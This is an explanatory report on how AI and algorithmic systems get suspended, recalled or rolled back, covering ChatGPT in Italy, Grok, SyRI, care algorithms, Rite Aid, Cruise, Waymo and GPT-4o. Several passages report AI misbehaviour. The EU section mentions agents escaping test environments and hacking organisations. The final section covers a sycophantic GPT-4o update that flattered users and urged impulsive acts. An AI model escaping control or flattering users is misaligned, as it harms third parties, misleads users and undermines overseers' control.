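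Neighbouring cameras are another substitute. After a city ends its contract, its drivers may still pass Flock cameras in the next town or at a shopping centre, since Flock also sells to private customers. Officers who have lost access could ask a colleague elsewhere to run a search, as Austin's police did with facial recognition. Local officers already appear to have searched Flock's network for federal agencies, since audits found searches with "ICE" or "immigration" entered as the reason.

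### What police say they lost

Flock says its cameras helped close about a million police investigations and find about 10,000 missing people in a year. It told Gioino that removing them means cases "will take longer to solve" and that some victims may never get justice. Rhode Island's police chiefs made a similar argument about Providence, adding that other towns' forces also rely on the city's cameras. If they are right, a city that ends its contract also makes it harder for neighbouring forces to solve cases.

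Police said plate readers helped them trace the man suspected of the December 2025 shooting at Brown University, whom they found dead in a storage unit in New Hampshire. Tempe's mayor agreed that the cameras had helped officers do their jobs, even as he took them down. But Flock's figures do not show how many investigations would have failed without a camera. An officer may search for a plate in a case that a witness or a fingerprint would have solved anyway.

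EFF, which campaigns against the technology, says officials in Hays County and San Marcos, Texas, asked for proof that the license plate readers worked and received none. The readers' mistakes also take up police time. In Los Angeles, an inspector general's audit alleged that in two months police had investigated 161 car owners whose vehicles Flock had wrongly flagged as stolen.

Researchers could get better evidence from the cancellations by comparing how many stolen cars police recovered before and after a shutdown, both in cities that cancelled and in similar cities that kept their contracts. Tempe would be a good place to start, because it had no record of misuse and has ruled out a replacement. Denver switched to Axon, so the same comparison there would measure the difference between two suppliers rather than the effect of having no cameras.

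## Orders from regulators and courts

Unlike a city that cancels a contract, regulators and courts can force an unwilling supplier or agency to withdraw an AI system and set conditions for the system's return. Italy's privacy regulator did both with ChatGPT in spring 2023. Economists have since used the four-week suspension to study what people do when a popular AI product becomes unavailable.

### How Italy suspended ChatGPT

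On 20 March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI confirmed that strangers might also have seen names, email addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of subscribers' payment cards. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened an inquiry, and its president issued an emergency order on 30 March.

The order relied on Article 58(2)(f) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which lets national authorities limit or ban the processing of personal data. The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) lists four suspected problems. OpenAI had not properly told people it was collecting their data, and it had no legal basis for training its models on that data. ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about real people. ChatGPT also had no age check, although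 OpenAI's rules excluded children under 13.

The Garante limited the processing of data about people in Italy but did not block a website. OpenAI responded by cutting off Italian users itself, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. *Unpopular Policies, Ineffective Bans* (2024), a study of the suspension, dates the outage from 31 March to 28 April.

OpenAI's executives met the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (the Garante) by video on 5 April and soon asked it to lift the order. On 11 April the Garante set nine conditions in its *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). The table groups the conditions alongside what OpenAI reported doing.

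| What the Garante required | Deadline | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| A notice explaining how OpenAI trains models on personal data, shown to users before they register or return | 30 April | Published a policy and linked to it from the home, log-in and registration pages |
| A way for users and non-users to object to the use of their data | 30 April | Provided online forms |
| Correction of false personal information, or deletion if correction was technically impossible | 30 April | Offered deletion and said it was still researching correction |
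| A legal basis for training on users' data other than their contract | 30 April | Chose "legitimate interest", which does not require consent |
| An age gate | 30 April | Asked new users for a date of birth and existing users to confirm their age |
| A plan for verifying ages | 31 May, for use by 30 September | Listed options in May and chose an outside company, Yoti, in September |
| An information campaign in the Italian media, with content agreed in advance | 15 May | Ran a newspaper interview and advertisements without the Garante's agreement |

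The Garante had agreed to suspend its order as soon as OpenAI met the conditions due on 30 April. On 28 April OpenAI reported that it had met them and announced that ChatGPT was back, according to ANSA's *ChatGPT available in Italy again* (2023). The Garante therefore had little time to check the changes before people were using the product again. Italians gained a clearer notice and a way to opt out of training, but a child could still get past the age gate by typing a false date of birth. None of the conditions required OpenAI to retrain its models.

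### What the suspension did to users

The best-known estimate of the effects of Italy's ChatGPT suspension appeared while it was still in force. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) reported that Italian programmers' output fell by about 50% in the first two working days. The paper studied more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared the change in Italy with that in Austria and France over the same days.

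The 50% fall was in a single activity, releasing a version of a program for others to install. On an average day about 2.4% of users did this, and in Italy the figure fell by 1.2 percentage points. The fall appeared only among users who listed an employer or other organisation, and it had disappeared by the third working day. Broader measures of activity showed no clear change.

Kreitmeir and Raschky's second paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), replaces their first and reaches a different conclusion. They followed more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison, and looked at the four working days before the suspension and the four after. Overall, Italians were about as likely as before to produce code, but they closed fewer "issues" (bug reports and requests on a project's to-do list).

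Less experienced users, meaning those who joined GitHub in 2017 or later, did more. Their chance of producing something on a given day rose by about two percentage points, against an average of 23%, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. ChatGPT may have been giving novices faulty code that they struggled to correct, or it may have distracted them. The data don't show which explanation is right, and results from four days before Easter reveal little about a long ban. The coding tools of 2026 are also far better than the ChatGPT of early 2023, so losing one now would probably hurt a programmer more.

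Many Italians looked for ways around the block, such as virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country. According to the 2023 paper, Google searches about VPNs in Italy on the first working day were 52 points higher on a 100-point index than expected from the pattern in other EU countries. They averaged 21 points higher over the week. The number of people using Tor bridges, hidden entry points to a network that conceals a user's location, rose by about 9%. *Beyond Code* (2025), another study of programmers, found that VPN searches returned to their earlier level once the suspension ended.

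Searching for a VPN does not prove that someone used one, and many employers forbid them on work computers. Evidence from finance suggests that use did fall. In *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues used software to detect AI-written text in financial analysts' reports. Analysts in Italy used AI less during the suspension, and they issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies. The working-paper version, *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, also found a wider gap between the buying and selling prices of shares, which usually means that traders are less sure what a company is worth.

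The suspension therefore reduced use without ending it. Programmers could also legally switch to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that runs on OpenAI's technology and stayed available throughout.

### The fine that a court annulled

The Garante and OpenAI kept arguing after ChatGPT returned. In May 2023 the Garante objected strongly to the newspaper campaign, which it had not approved. OpenAI then offered television and radio messages, and the Garante replied that these too were unlikely to reach enough people. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month information campaign. It faulted OpenAI for the failed campaign and found that the company had also not reported the March data leak to it, had begun training without first showing a legal basis, had not informed people properly and had not verified ages.

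OpenAI challenged the decision in court. In March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that the company provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026, the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law.

The case depended on which country's regulator could act. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with an EU base answers mainly to the regulator of the country where that base is. OpenAI had no EU base when it launched ChatGPT, so any national authority could investigate it. In February 2024, after the Garante had started formal proceedings, the Irish regulator recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its EU base. The Garante referred the breaches it considered ongoing to the Irish regulator and kept those it considered finished.

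The court ruled that the Garante should have sent the entire case to Ireland. It relied on an opinion in which the European Data Protection Board said that a company's change of base raises questions "mainly" about continuing breaches. The Garante had read this as excluding breaches that had already ended. The court held that "mainly" does not mean "only", and that a case must move if the company acquires an EU base before the final decision.

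*Establish, Then Escape?*, a critique by legal scholars, argues that the judgment may leave nobody able to punish a company for what it does at launch. Ireland had no connection with OpenAI's conduct in 2022 and early 2023, so it may have no power over that conduct. The scholars give the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that a dozen European authorities are investigating. Under the court's reasoning, DeepSeek could defeat every pending fine by opening an EU office and having it recognised in time. The scholars suggest that the EU's Court of Justice may have to settle the question.

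The judgment does not prevent another emergency suspension. The court noted that the GDPR still lets any national authority take provisional measures for up to three months when people's rights need urgent protection. But a regulator that can only pause a product, not punish the company, has less bargaining power once the pause ends. The annulment also cancelled the six-month campaign, so Italians never got the one the Garante had wanted since 2023. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) notes that the Garante had removed the decision from its own website.

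### Three blocks on Grok

In January 2026, three Asian governments blocked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, because people were using it to produce sexualised pictures of real women and, in some cases, children. Indonesia blocked it on 10 January, Malaysia the next day, and the Philippines within a week.

Malaysia's communications regulator demanded technical safeguards to prevent such pictures, having already rejected a reply from X, Musk's social network, that relied mainly on users to report them. Indonesia asked X to explain how it would stop the misuse, and officials in the Philippines objected to the image-editing feature itself. All three governments then accepted the company's assurances. The Philippines restored access after about a week and Malaysia on 23 January. Indonesia followed on 1 February but warned that it could block Grok again.

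By then X had limited image generation to paying users and announced that Grok would stop editing photographs to put real people in revealing clothing, and would refuse some requests depending on the law where the user was. Besides the blocks, X faced investigations by regulators in Britain, California and the EU. Reuters reporters who tested Grok later that month could still get sexualised pictures, even after telling it that the people shown had not consented.

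Italy took a milder approach, formally warning people who use Grok, ChatGPT or the fake-nude app Clothoff to imitate someone's voice or appearance (Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, 2026). The warning leaves the products running and relies on compliance from people who are already ignoring their victims' wishes.

### The EU's power to withdraw a model

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Article 93 lets it ask a provider to comply with the law, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can first hold talks with the provider and make the provider's commitments binding. A provider that refuses a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

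This power could solve the problem that the Garante could not overcome, because one authority acts for the whole EU. The Commission had not withdrawn a model by early December 2026, and the first cases to test its powers were still at an early stage. They concern incidents that summer in which AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations. OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's Claude attacked three organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on the inquiries in October.

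Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission responded that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). One of its questions was whether the agents had hit any organisations in the EU.

The Commission may not have the power to act on these incidents, because the AI Act exempts research and the agents escaped during tests. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks. In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers disagreed about whether the Act reached that far. Even if it does, withdrawal would be a poor remedy for this kind of accident, since a developer can keep testing a model it no longer sells.

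The Commission also moved much more slowly than Italy's Garante, which issued an emergency order ten days after a reported bug. Almost five months after OpenAI disclosed its breach in July, the Commission had yet to open a formal case. However, a temporary order needs only a suspicion, while a decision to withdraw a model from 27 countries would have to survive a challenge from a company with a great deal to lose.

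### The Dutch ruling against SyRI

Courts usually take longer than regulators, but they can strike down the law that permits a system. SyRI, short for "system risk indication", let Dutch agencies combine their records, including those on taxes, benefits, housing and debts. Software searched these for patterns that suggested fraud and flagged people for investigation. Authorities used it in poorer neighbourhoods, and the government would not reveal how the risk model worked.

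A coalition of civil rights groups, a trade union and two well-known writers sued the state in 2018. On 5 February 2020 the district court in The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The judges accepted that the state may use new technology against fraud. But nobody outside the government could check the model, and people it flagged could not find out or defend themselves. The court concluded that the law did not strike a fair balance between fighting fraud and protecting privacy, and it declared the relevant provisions unenforceable.

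Johnson and colleagues describe SyRI as having wrongly flagged thousands of people, but the judges did not count its mistakes or base their ruling on them. (The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, was a separate case.) Improving the model would therefore not have saved SyRI unless the law had improved too. The government chose not to appeal and has not brought SyRI back.

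Large-scale data linking has returned in another form. In December 2020, ten months after the ruling, the lower house of parliament passed a bill to let named partnerships of police, tax officials, municipalities and other bodies pool their data. Opponents called it "Super SyRI", and the Dutch privacy regulator advised the senate to reject it. The senate passed an amended version in June 2024, and the law began to take effect in 2025. It mainly targets organised crime, money laundering and complex public safety cases rather than the benefit fraud SyRI searched for, but it again lets some of the same bodies combine data on people who are not yet suspected of anything.

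### Home care in Arkansas and Idaho

Arkansas's Medicaid program pays for carers to help disabled and elderly people at home. Until 2016 nurses decided how many hours each person needed. That January the state began using an algorithm that sorted people into groups by their answers to a long questionnaire and gave everyone in a group the same number of hours. Many people lost a large part of their care although their health had not improved. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32.

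Legal Aid of Arkansas, which represents poor people free of charge, sued in federal and state courts. The lawsuits uncovered mistakes in the software, including one that miscalculated the hours of people with cerebral palsy, but Legal Aid won the state case on procedural grounds. In May 2018 a judge ruled that the department had not properly told the public about the change or invited comments on it, and barred it from using the algorithm. Officials tried to bring the algorithm back within days through an emergency rule, and the judge blocked that too.

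The state had to replace the algorithm quickly. Since January 2019 it has set hours by allotting time to each task a person needs help with, such as bathing or eating. It uses a separate computerised assessment to decide who qualifies for care. The algorithm was in use for less than two and a half years, but a federal lawsuit for damages continued until 2023, five years after the state stopped using it. The state settled for several hundred thousand dollars, which compensated only the people who had sued.

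In 2011 Idaho used a new formula to set care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities, and some people's budgets fell sharply. When they asked why, officials said the formula was a trade secret. The ACLU of Idaho sued in January 2012 and obtained the formula and the data behind it. The state had discarded most of its original records because they were incomplete or contained errors, then built the formula from the rest.

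Temporary court orders protected many people's budgets while the case continued. In March 2016 a federal judge ruled that Idaho's formula produced arbitrary results and violated the constitutional right to due process, which requires a fair procedure before the state takes away a benefit. By then the case had grown into a class action for about 4,000 people. A settlement the court approved in January 2017 required Idaho to develop and test a new method and to explain its decisions to the people affected. Idaho was still working on the method years later.

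The Arkansas ruling left the department free, in principle, to reintroduce its algorithm after a proper consultation, and its emergency rule shows it wanted to. The Idaho ruling required officials to fix the formula and give people a fair way to challenge its results, which made the judgment harder to get round and the replacement slower to build. In both states, organisations that charge their clients nothing paid for years of legal work that someone losing a few hours of care a week could not normally afford.

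### Rite Aid's five-year prohibition

From 2012 to 2020, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of US stores to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. The system produced thousands of false matches. Staff followed customers, told them to leave or searched them, in one case an 11-year-old girl. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that Rite Aid's failure to take reasonable steps to prevent this harm was an unfair practice under consumer law. The FTC also said that false matches were more likely in areas with mainly Black or Asian residents.

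In December 2023, Rite Aid agreed to a settlement that banned it from using facial recognition for security in its stores for five years. It also had to delete the images and the models it had built from them. If it used similar technology after that, it would have to test the system for errors, tell customers about it and stop using it if it could not control the risks.

The FTC monitors compliance with such an order largely through the company's own reports and does not routinely inspect stores. Rite Aid's chief executive must certify compliance each year, an outside assessor reviews the company's data security, and the company must keep records that the FTC can demand. If Rite Aid breaks the order, the FTC can take it to court. This is a stronger check than Amazon or Microsoft offered on their promises, because a false certificate has legal consequences.

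The prohibition did not end any active use, because Rite Aid had stopped using facial recognition more than three years earlier. The company was already bankrupt when it settled, and the prohibition was still in force when it closed its last stores in October 2025. The order did not bind other retailers, but it served as a warning about what the FTC might consider unfair.

### Speed, cost and how long the orders lasted

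| Order | How long it took to stop the use | How long the stop lasted | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, ChatGPT | 11 days from the data leak | Four weeks | New notices and an age gate; fine annulled |
| Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines, Grok | Days to weeks from the public outcry | One to three weeks | Limits on image editing |
| Netherlands, SyRI | Nearly two years from the lawsuit | Still stopped | A law allowing other data linking |
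| Arkansas, home care | More than two years from the first cuts | Still stopped | A different assessment in 2019 |
| Idaho, home care | Four years from the lawsuit, with earlier temporary protection | Still stopped | A replacement that took years |
| Rite Aid | It had already stopped | Five years ordered | The chain closed |

The quick orders were short partly because regulators meant them to be. Italy's Garante wanted notices and an age gate, and it lifted the suspension when OpenAI provided them. Such a suspension works best when the supplier can make the required change in days and loses money while it waits, as was the case with OpenAI. Neither condition holds for a benefits agency, which may have no other process ready and saves money when an algorithm cuts people's care.

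Courts were slower partly because they had to decide whether someone had broken the law. Italy's regulator left that question until after it had acted. Its emergency order against OpenAI took effect within a day, but its finding that the company had broken the law took another 19 months, and a court then overturned it. Regulators that issue permits, as some do for driverless cars, have an easier task because a company without a permit cannot operate during a dispute.

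The harms also fell on different people. ChatGPT's users lost a tool for four weeks, and the studies found small and mixed effects on their work. In Arkansas, people went without help to eat, wash or get out of bed while the case moved through the courts. Temporary orders are most valuable in cases like theirs. The judge in Idaho protected people with such an order years before he ruled on the formula.

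## Suspended permits and recalls of driverless cars

US regulators deal with dangerous driverless cars in two main ways. States that require permits can suspend them, and federal law requires manufacturers to recall vehicles with safety defects. California used its permits to stop Cruise's driverless cars in 2023 and to keep Waymo's off the freeways in 2026. Waymo has recalled thousands of cars at a time, usually by updating their software, but two of the problems it tried to fix came back.

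### How permits and recalls work

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can suspend or revoke a permit immediately if it finds an unreasonable risk to public safety. According to the DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), a suspension has no set length, and the company has to satisfy the DMV before it can get its permit back. The DMV can also leave a permit in place and restrict it, for example by excluding freeways. It shares jurisdiction over driverless cars with the state's utilities commission. The San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney applauds DMV decision and reiterates call on CPUC* (2023) describes how the city had to ask the commission to make companies meet safety requirements before they expanded.

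Recalls apply nationwide. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), notify owners and repair the defect free of charge. The report gives the number of vehicles, the fault, how the manufacturer found it and the remedy. When Waymo reported a fault in May 2026 without describing a final remedy, NHTSA told it to file an amended report.

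When an ordinary car is recalled, the owner has to take it to a dealer, and some never do. Waymo owns its whole fleet and updates the software itself. Its cars can stay in service during a recall, so the recall is usually a repair rather than a rollback. It becomes a partial rollback if the company restricts where the cars may drive until the repair is ready.

### Uber's halt in 2018

On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber stopped its self-driving cars in every city within a day, and Arizona's governor suspended Uber's permission to test in the state the following week. Federal investigators later blamed the safety driver, who had been watching a video on her phone, and Uber's poor safety procedures.

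Uber closed its Arizona programme in May but returned to public roads in Pittsburgh that December, with two employees in each car. Two years later it sold its self-driving unit to Aurora, another developer. It has since offered rides in Waymo's driverless cars through its app.

### Cruise after the San Francisco crash

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, which General Motors (GM) controlled. The car braked, ran her over and stopped. Its detection system did not register that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

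Cruise employees described the crash to NHTSA on a video call the next morning but left out the dragging. They tried to show a recording, but technical problems kept the crucial part from playing, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California). Cruise gave NHTSA the full video later that day, but its written report omitted the dragging, even though it had to cover events after the crash. A second report on 11 October omitted it too. Cruise first described the dragging in a report on 3 November, according to NHTSA's *Consent Order*.

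By then the DMV had suspended Cruise's permits to carry the public and to test without a driver. It did so on 24 October, finding that the cars were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test with a safety driver. The DMV had told Cruise how to apply for reinstatement, although Newsday described the permit as revoked.

The DMV's order covered only California. Cruise also operated in other cities, including Austin and Houston (Wessling, 2024, *GM will no longer fund Cruise’s robotaxi development*), and it chose to stop its driverless cars there too.

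| Step | Date | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension of driverless permits in California | 24 October 2023 | The DMV |
| Halt to driverless operations elsewhere | Late October 2023 | Cruise |
| Recall of 950 cars for a software update | November 2023 | Cruise, under federal recall law |
| $1.5 million penalty and regular safety reports | September 2024 | NHTSA, by agreement with Cruise |
| $500,000 fine and a compliance programme | November 2024 | Federal prosecutors, by agreement with Cruise |
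| End of the robotaxi business | December 2024 | GM |

The agreement with NHTSA was meant to keep Cruise under close watch for at least two years. Every 90 days, the company had to report its mileage by postcode, software updates, known traffic violations and progress against its own safety benchmarks. GM gave up on robotaxis 11 weeks after the agreement took effect.

*General Motors to stop funding its Cruise robotaxi business* (Mathews, 2024) reports that GM blamed the decision on growing competition and the time and money it would need to expand the business. *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business* (Reuters, 2024) reports that GM had invested more than $10 billion in Cruise since 2016 and that it moved the unit into its work on driver assistance.

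The two fines came to about 0.02% of that investment, so they can hardly have driven GM out. The suspension probably did more damage, because Cruise lost more than a year in its main market while Waymo was expanding. But the suspension was indefinite rather than permanent and covered only one state, and the DMV had left a way for Cruise to return if its owner was willing to keep funding it. GM instead ended the driverless service permanently everywhere.

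### The school bus recall, step by step

Waymo programs its cars to get out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. In mid-September 2025, it gave most of its fleet new software that changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. After the update, some cars that had stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights wrongly calculated that they were blocking it and drove on. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, gives most of the dates below.

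| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 September 2025 | A car slows for a school bus and then moves on too early, the first known case |
| October | Waymo's engineers find the cause, and NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | A Waymo safety committee approves an urgent update |
| 5–17 November | Waymo updates every affected car |
| 2 December | Waymo's safety board decides to hold a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, covering 3,067 cars |

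Waymo finished the repair more than three weeks before it filed the recall. It told NHTSA that it had validated the update and installed it on every car, but the filing includes no test results. *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025) reported that Waymo also refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service around schools, because it believed the update was enough.

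Austin's school district had counted 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses by November 2025, according to The Robot Report. Five came after Waymo had assured the district that software updates would solve the problem, and in one case a pupil was still in the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, then opened an inquiry that covers incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026, two months after Waymo completed the update.

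On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a "recall query", an investigation into whether a recall worked, covering 2,895 Waymo cars. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said it had updated all the cars, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA has not yet determined whether the update failed or a different fault is causing the same behaviour.

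Waymo responded that it had received no school bus citation since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). That is somewhat encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a car can pass a bus without getting a citation, as happened in the first known case.

### Waymo's return to the freeway

In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past closure signs into freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it improved how its cars handled closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into closed lanes, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. Waymo reported in its filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026), that the software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone or gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards.

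Waymo recalled 3,871 cars in June to install software meant to recognise construction zones better and slow down in them. It began the installation on 16 June, resumed freeway trips on 25 June and finished the installation on 29 June.

By autumn Waymo's cars were driving into closed lanes again. According to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), the company recorded eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none involving a collision or injury. On 10 November, another Waymo briefly used the hard shoulder to try to pass police officers who were slowing traffic.

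The DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways from 11 November. A DMV spokesman said the latest incidents came after "prior restrictions and corrective actions" that followed incidents in May, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Waymo must show the DMV that it has corrected the problem. The company also stopped freeway trips in every other market, which the order did not require, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

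| Recall | Cars | Fault | Remedy | Did the problem recur? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Passed stopped school buses | Software update | Yes, cause under investigation |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed but did not stop for deep water on faster roads | Limits on where and when cars drive, with a final fix to follow | Not known |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Entered freeway construction zones | Freeway restrictions, then an update | Yes, by October |
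| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes | No freeway driving, with a final fix to follow | Too early to tell |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Did not stay stopped for police hand signals | Software update | Too early to tell |

Waymo can limit its cars' use quickly, as the flooding recall shows. On 20 April an empty car detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and kept going. Waymo restricted driving in places and weather with a high risk of flooding that same day, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). It had no final fix when it filed the recall in May. Keeping a car away from a hazard is much easier than teaching it to handle one. A restriction is also easier to verify, since a car kept off freeways cannot enter a freeway construction zone.

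### Why cars are easier to stop

California suspended Cruise 22 days after the crash and restricted Waymo two days after three of its cars entered a construction zone, whereas courts took years to stop the algorithms that cut people's home care in Arkansas and Idaho. The best explanation for California's speed is that driverless cars need a permit there. The DMV can act before anyone has proved a case in court, and the company then has to show that its cars are safe enough to return. Waymo kept driving in Austin, where the school district had detailed evidence against it but no permit it could suspend.

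Cruise and Waymo both stopped cars in places where California had no authority, so California's permit rules do not explain all of the stoppages. The companies may have feared another crash, or orders from other states.

Waymo knows which software each car is running, so it can report that all 3,067 cars have an update. Amazon, by contrast, has never published how many police departments lost access to its facial recognition. A full count can confirm that a company has installed a repair, but evidence from the road is still needed to show that the repair works. Incidents continued after the school bus recall had reached every affected car.

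At the time of the Cruise crash, companies had to report certain crashes to NHTSA within a day of learning of them and update the report on the tenth day. Cruise concealed the most important fact in its first two reports, but the requirement still gave investigators a written record to compare with the video and made the omission a punishable offence.

It explains much less about Waymo's recalls, because the school bus and construction zone incidents under the original faults caused no known collisions. Waymo found some of these incidents through its own monitoring. Schools, police and other drivers saw others, whereas bystanders can't see a benefits algorithm make a mistake. One driver filmed the car that tried to pass the police (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

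Companies that control the software in driverless cars can stop them quickly, but companies behind other AI products can have the same control. OpenAI could cut off ChatGPT in Italy within a day of the regulator's order, and Flock controlled the cameras that Evanston struggled to turn off. The important difference from Flock is that Waymo also owns the cars, runs the service and holds the permit, so a regulator deals with only one company, which loses its right to operate if it disobeys. Privately owned cars would be harder to withdraw.

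The same control over a fleet's software can also spread a fault. Waymo's school bus problem began with an update that reached most of the fleet within weeks. Waymo wrote another update to correct it, while chatbot developers have sometimes restored an earlier version instead.

### The robotaxis that kept running

Driverless rides continued after Cruise withdrew. GM left the market as Waymo was expanding to more cities and Tesla was planning its own service, according to Transport Topics' *GM to Wind Down Robotaxi Operations Championed by CEO Barra*. By November 2026 Waymo was operating in 15 US cities. The number of cars in Waymo's recalls grew from 3,067 to 4,488 in a year, though the later figure also includes cars with a newer generation of its driving system.

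Whether this growth is a failure of the rollback depends on how safe the remaining cars are. Cruise lost its permits over its own cars and conduct, and the DMV never found that all driverless cars were too dangerous. Waymo says its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If that is right, suspending its whole service could put people at greater risk by sending them back to human-driven cars. But this average is weak evidence of how Waymo's cars behave in freeway construction zones, so it is a better argument against a complete suspension than against the restriction California chose.

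Growth also increases the harm a bad update can do. Claims Journal carried reports in October 2026 that Waymo planned to expand its fleet to 20,000 cars. A fault across a fleet that size would affect more than six times as many cars as the school bus fault did.

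## Withdrawing a chatbot or a model version

A developer that runs a chatbot on its own servers can usually undo a bad update within a day or two by restoring the previous version. Retiring a model for good is technically no harder, but its users may resist. OpenAI has done both with GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's default model for more than a year. The company reversed an update in April 2025, removed the model that August, brought it back within days and retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. In December 2026 software developers could still pay to use two old versions of GPT-4o.

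### How a developer switches versions

A model version is a set of files that hold the model's trained parameters, and a developer normally keeps the old files when it releases a new version. Routing software sends each user's message to servers that have loaded a particular version. To change versions, the developer loads the new files on some servers and redirects messages to them.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company checks a ChatGPT update before releasing it to everyone. It runs the new version on stored sets of questions, has experienced staff talk to it, and tests its safety. It then gives the new version to a small number of users and compares their ratings and habits with those of other users in an A/B test. If the results look good, the company releases the update to everyone and watches for complaints and unusual behaviour.

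Monitoring software can catch some faults. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after releasing it, because automated tools had detected a rise in flagged content, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

To restore an earlier version, the developer reloads its files and sends traffic back to it, usually in stages so that the service does not fail. A quicker but weaker remedy is to edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that the developer adds to each conversation. This changes how the model behaves without changing what it learned in training. A developer can also withdraw a model partially, by refusing requests from one country, as OpenAI did in Italy, or by sending one kind of conversation to a different model.

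### The app and the programming interface

OpenAI decides which models appear in ChatGPT's menu. It also sells access to its models through an application programming interface (API), which lets other firms' software send requests to a model they choose. OpenAI retires models from ChatGPT and the API on separate timetables, so a model can disappear from ChatGPT and remain available through the API.

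API customers can request a snapshot, which is a frozen, dated version of a model, or use a name that OpenAI points to whichever version is current. One such name, chatgpt-4o-latest, pointed to the version of GPT-4o that ChatGPT was using. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, notes that OpenAI planned in March 2025 to put that version's improvements into a dated snapshot, but had not done so by August 2026. The newest GPT-4o snapshot dates from November 2024.

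### The flattering update of April 2025

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models partly by scoring their answers with several "reward signals" and adjusting the models to produce more of what scores well. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. The new version praised users excessively, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

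Before release, OpenAI had no test for whether the model was too eager to please. Its other tests looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version, but a test of whether people like the answers cannot detect this problem. Some staff testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and OpenAI released it anyway.

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* cites a Financial Times report, published two weeks before the update, that OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources for safety testing. More time might have helped, but only if OpenAI had used it to test for flattery or had taken its staff's doubts more seriously.

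OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, users' feedback and the company's own monitoring had made it clear that something was wrong. OpenAI edited the system prompt late that night and on Monday began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Free users got the old version back first and paying users later on Tuesday, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

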